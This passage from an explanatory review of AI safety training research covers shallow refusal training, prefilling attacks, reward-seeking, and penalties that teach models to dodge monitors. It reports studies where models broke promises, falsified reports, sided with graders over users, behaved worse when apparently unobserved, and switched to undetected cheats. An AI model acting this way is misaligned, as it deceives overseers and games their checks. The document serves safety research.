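The penalty uses a harm score between 0 and 1 for the complete answer. Let h_t be the expected harm score after the model has written t tokens, averaged over the ways it might continue. Young proves that the penalty's gradient at position t is the covariance between h_t and ∇ log π for the token at that position. If every possible token there leaves the expected harm unchanged, the gradient at that position is zero.

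Suppose a model starts its answer to a harmful request with "Sorry" 60% of the time and "Sure" 40% of the time, and all the answers that start with "Sure", and only those, count as harmful. The expected harm is 0.4 before the first word. Afterwards it is 0 if the word was "Sorry" and 1 if it was "Sure", whatever the model writes next, so the penalty provides a training signal only for the first word.

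Young uses the term "harm horizon" for the last position that can still affect the harm score. After that position, nothing in the objective pushes the model away from the reference model's behaviour. This would explain the known weakness to prefilling attacks, in which someone supplies the first words of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. Young cites experiments from 2025 which found that safety training changes a model's probabilities mainly in the first few tokens. A prefilling attack skips those tokens, so the model continues from a point where safety training has changed little.

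The paper concludes that shallow safety training is the optimal solution to the standard objective and that better optimisation can't fix it. This seems too strong, because an answer can often still become harmless after a bad start. Suppose the reference model breaks off and refuses in 10% of cases after "Sure", and the cost model scores those answers as harmless. The exponential formula for the best policy under a KL penalty then raises the log-odds of breaking off by λ. With λ = 5, the best policy breaks off 94% of the time, even if someone else wrote the "Sure", so a trained model that continues anyway has not fully optimised its objective.

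Young's formula still helps explain why training falls short. At the start of training in this example, the first word accounts for 84% of the variance in harm, and the later choice to break off accounts for the other 16%. The training signal for breaking off is also proportional to how often the model says "Sure". If training lowers that rate from 40% to 0.1%, the signal becomes 400 times weaker, quite possibly before the model has learned to break off.

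The proposed remedy is a second penalty, with coefficient μ, on the probability that the model's next token does not begin a retreat, such as "Sorry". Designers apply it after starting the model partway through harmful answers. Beyond the harm horizon, the best policy's log-odds of retreating at position t are higher than the reference model's by μ·γ^(t−1), where γ discounts later positions. If the reference model retreats 1% of the time, μ = 5 without a discount raises this to 60%. With γ = 0.9, the rate at the twentieth token is only about 2%.

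This result guarantees only a token that usually starts a refusal, and the rest of the answer may still be harmful. Young also notes that refusing in the middle of an answer can be worse than finishing it with some context. Young reports no experiments, but argues that the theory explains why training on examples of recovery has worked for others. Because all positions share the same weights, training the first word may also change later ones, and the analysis of where the pressure falls doesn't account for this.

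### Whether a trained model pursues reward

The habits a model learns in training need not refer to reward or penalties. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner, who also worked on attainable utility preservation, argued against the common expectation that capable trained models will pursue reward for its own sake. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. In his example, an agent rewarded for eating pizza would have to choose the reward over the pizza.

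Turner argues that policy-gradient training doesn't generally produce such agents. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, and these may have been about pizza rather than reward. By the same reasoning, a penalty weakens the computations that led to a violation but doesn't necessarily make the model averse to penalties. This would be good for the phone agent if training left it with a habit of verifying callers.

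But training can leave a model with the wrong habit. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a 2022 experiment in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right instead. The coin had always been at the right-hand end of the level, so both habits earned full reward. A penalty for missing the coin would not have helped, because an agent that ran to the end never missed it in training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. In an earlier medical example, a pneumonia classifier learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of signs of the disease.

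Neither system had a concept of a grader. Language models are trained on a lot of text about graders and training, so they could more plausibly develop a habit of working out what the grader will reward. Turner's argument doesn't rule this out, because reward can also strengthen reasoning about the reward itself.

### Measuring reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research set out to measure this habit. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically when the grader rewards what the designers want, so the researchers changed the models' beliefs about what the grader rewards to tell the two apart.

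For each test, they fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented news articles, memos and papers. In one copy's documents, for example, the grader preferred double quotes in computer code and users preferred single quotes. The other copy's documents had these preferences the other way round. The measure is

(share of code with double quotes when the grader prefers them) − (share when users prefer them)

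A positive difference means the model sides with the grader. The documents have to include an opposing party because models in early tests inferred one party's wishes from another's.

To test the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On the other three sets of tasks, it did not show that the version trained to please users preferred them to the grader, possibly because that training was less effective.

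They then tested four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run meant to improve capabilities, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's preference for the grader grew during training, while its preferences between the other parties changed little.

Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete its coding task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke its promise.

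| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task and leadership wants honesty | Documents say the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference in log-odds between the two columns rose from about 0.7 to 4.2. The late checkpoint's 87% is close to its rate before it saw any documents, so the larger change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. The difference also widened in a second test, where the model could falsify a regulatory report.

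A penalty would probably make such a model's measured rate of broken promises much lower by teaching it that the grader penalizes them. However, the improvement would depend on the model predicting that the grader is present and still penalizes them. Suppose a phone agent skips the identity check in 2% of the calls it classifies as graded and in 60% of the others. If it classifies all test calls as graded, the designers measure a violation rate of 2%. If it classifies only half of the live calls as graded, the violation rate in live calls is 31%.

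More training of the same kind may not solve this. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which training against deceptive behaviour generalised much worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

This evidence is limited because the o3 checkpoints are not the model that OpenAI released, and the increase was weaker on two of the four main sets of coding tasks. Fine-tuning on documents can also change more than the intended belief. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reported that the effect did not replicate on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. Such training therefore doesn't seem to produce reward-seeking automatically, and the result may depend on the amount and kind of training.

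Training that rewards cheating seems to encourage it. The average difference in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points for a version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to exploit flawed tests, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the difference was 15 points for the version trained this way and 2 for the original.

The results weaken the broader claim in Turner's essay but don't refute it. In one transcript, a user asks for an odd number, but a block of metadata mentions a grader that rewards even numbers. A late o3 checkpoint satisfies the grader instead of the user. This comes close to choosing reward over the task, though the researchers picked the transcript as an illustration. A model that breaks a promise to finish its coding task is a less clear case, because it still completes the task.

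### Varied training

Designers often hope that more varied training will rule out bad habits. It would have worked for the agent with the coin, since running to the right is a poor strategy when the coin moves around. But variety may also favour reward-seeking. In a mathematical toy model from *Physics of RL*, a reward-seeking strategy can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is diverse enough.

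A made-up example shows why. Suppose a habit suited to one environment starts out 1,000 times as likely as working out what the grader rewards. Suppose also that the full amount of training adds 10 to the natural logarithm of a strategy's relative probability if the strategy succeeds throughout. With a single environment, both gain 10 and the habit keeps its lead. If the designers spread the same training over 100 environments that each need a different habit, each habit gains only 0.1. Working out what the grader rewards succeeds in all of them, so it gains 10 and ends up about 20 times as likely as the habit.

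Honesty can also earn high reward across varied training environments if every grader rewards it. Training in varied environments would favour reward-seeking over honesty mainly where some graders reward dishonest answers, and a penalty can correct only the cases that the designers detect.

These arguments are still largely qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so researchers can compare and test such arguments quantitatively.

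### Penalising the cheating that a monitor detects

Ward and colleagues tested whether a penalty for one form of cheating also reduces others. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on number puzzles in which it must reach a target using each given number once. The model returns its solution as a small program, with a second program to test it, and earns full reward if the solution passes its own test. It can cheat by writing a test that always passes, by deleting the check that it has used each number once, or by replacing the puzzle with an easier one. The monitor detected only tests that always pass.

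Without a penalty, the model learned to write such tests most of the time. With a penalty, it stopped writing them completely but deleted the check in about 26% of attempts, up from 1.6% before reinforcement learning. The size of the penalty made little difference, which makes sense because an undetected cheat receives no penalty, whatever the coefficient. Someone who relied on the monitor would have concluded that the model no longer cheated.

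The objective was partly at fault here, since undetected cheating earned as much reward as an honest solution. But designers might have hoped that learning not to rig the test in one way would carry over to a closely related way, and it didn't. More generally, *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) explains that penalising what a monitor flags can teach a model to avoid the monitor.

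Cheating that persists despite a penalty may also affect the model's behaviour in other settings. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic as evidence that training on open reward hacking increases misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training.

Ward and colleagues propose using the monitor without a penalty. They add two small sets of weights to the model, one to keep and one to delete later. Attempts that the monitor flags keep their full reward but update only the set to be deleted, while all other attempts update both. The researchers also train the set they keep on separate programming problems that offer no way to cheat.

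After the deletion, the model hardly cheated, even in ways the monitor could not detect, and it solved about 16 percentage points more of the puzzles than before training. When both sets of weights learned from every attempt, the model still cheated about 22% of the time after the deletion, so the lower rate depended on confining the flagged attempts to one set. The reinforcement learning experiments used simple monitors and models of at most 8 billion parameters, and a more capable model might cheat in ways that have less in common.

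### Restraint that carries over

In other cases, good behaviour has generalised beyond the training examples. The model that Pandit and colleagues trained with a penalty gave mostly safe answers to jailbreak prompts it had never seen. Li and Shi also rely on generalisation, because they phase out their penalty once the agent complies and need it to keep complying afterwards.

The broadest improvement came from training on general traits instead of listed violations. In 2026, OpenAI researchers used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to encourage traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, and found improvements across several alignment tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) repeated the experiment with different data on GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model. The traits carried over to subjects outside the training scenarios, and the model became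 more robust to prompts that told it to adopt a harmful persona. Results for other models were much weaker, which Samyani and Jozdien attribute mainly to the quality of their data and to newer models having less room for improvement.

This training encouraged good traits instead of penalising bad ones, but that difference may matter less than it sounds because, as with the shaped rewards of Wang and colleagues, a bonus for every truthful answer is equivalent to an equal penalty for every untruthful one. It probably matters more that the score covered a broad trait in many realistic situations. A penalty on a broad trait might generalise equally well, as long as the grader could reliably recognise violations.

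Ward and colleagues' smaller experiments also suggest that penalties can be useful when combined with other methods. In one, a model with 135 million parameters answered simple questions and earned extra reward for filler words such as "actually" and "indeed", which the designers didn't want. The monitor detected all of these words except "indeed". With an ordinary penalty, the model learned to say "indeed" consistently. The method with removable weights prevented this, but in these experiments it also penalised flagged answers when training the weights the model would keep.

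A penalty at run time avoids part of the problem because it applies to each answer before the system gives it, whether or not the model stayed restrained after training. Suppose someone starts a harmful answer with "Sure" and the model breaks off in 10% of its continuations. Among 20 candidates, there is an 88% chance that at least one breaks off, and the system can select it. The chance is much lower if the model rarely breaks off, so the result still depends on training. The scorer is usually a trained model too, and if it has learned to recognise harmful openings instead of harmful content, it may pass a harmful answer that starts politely.
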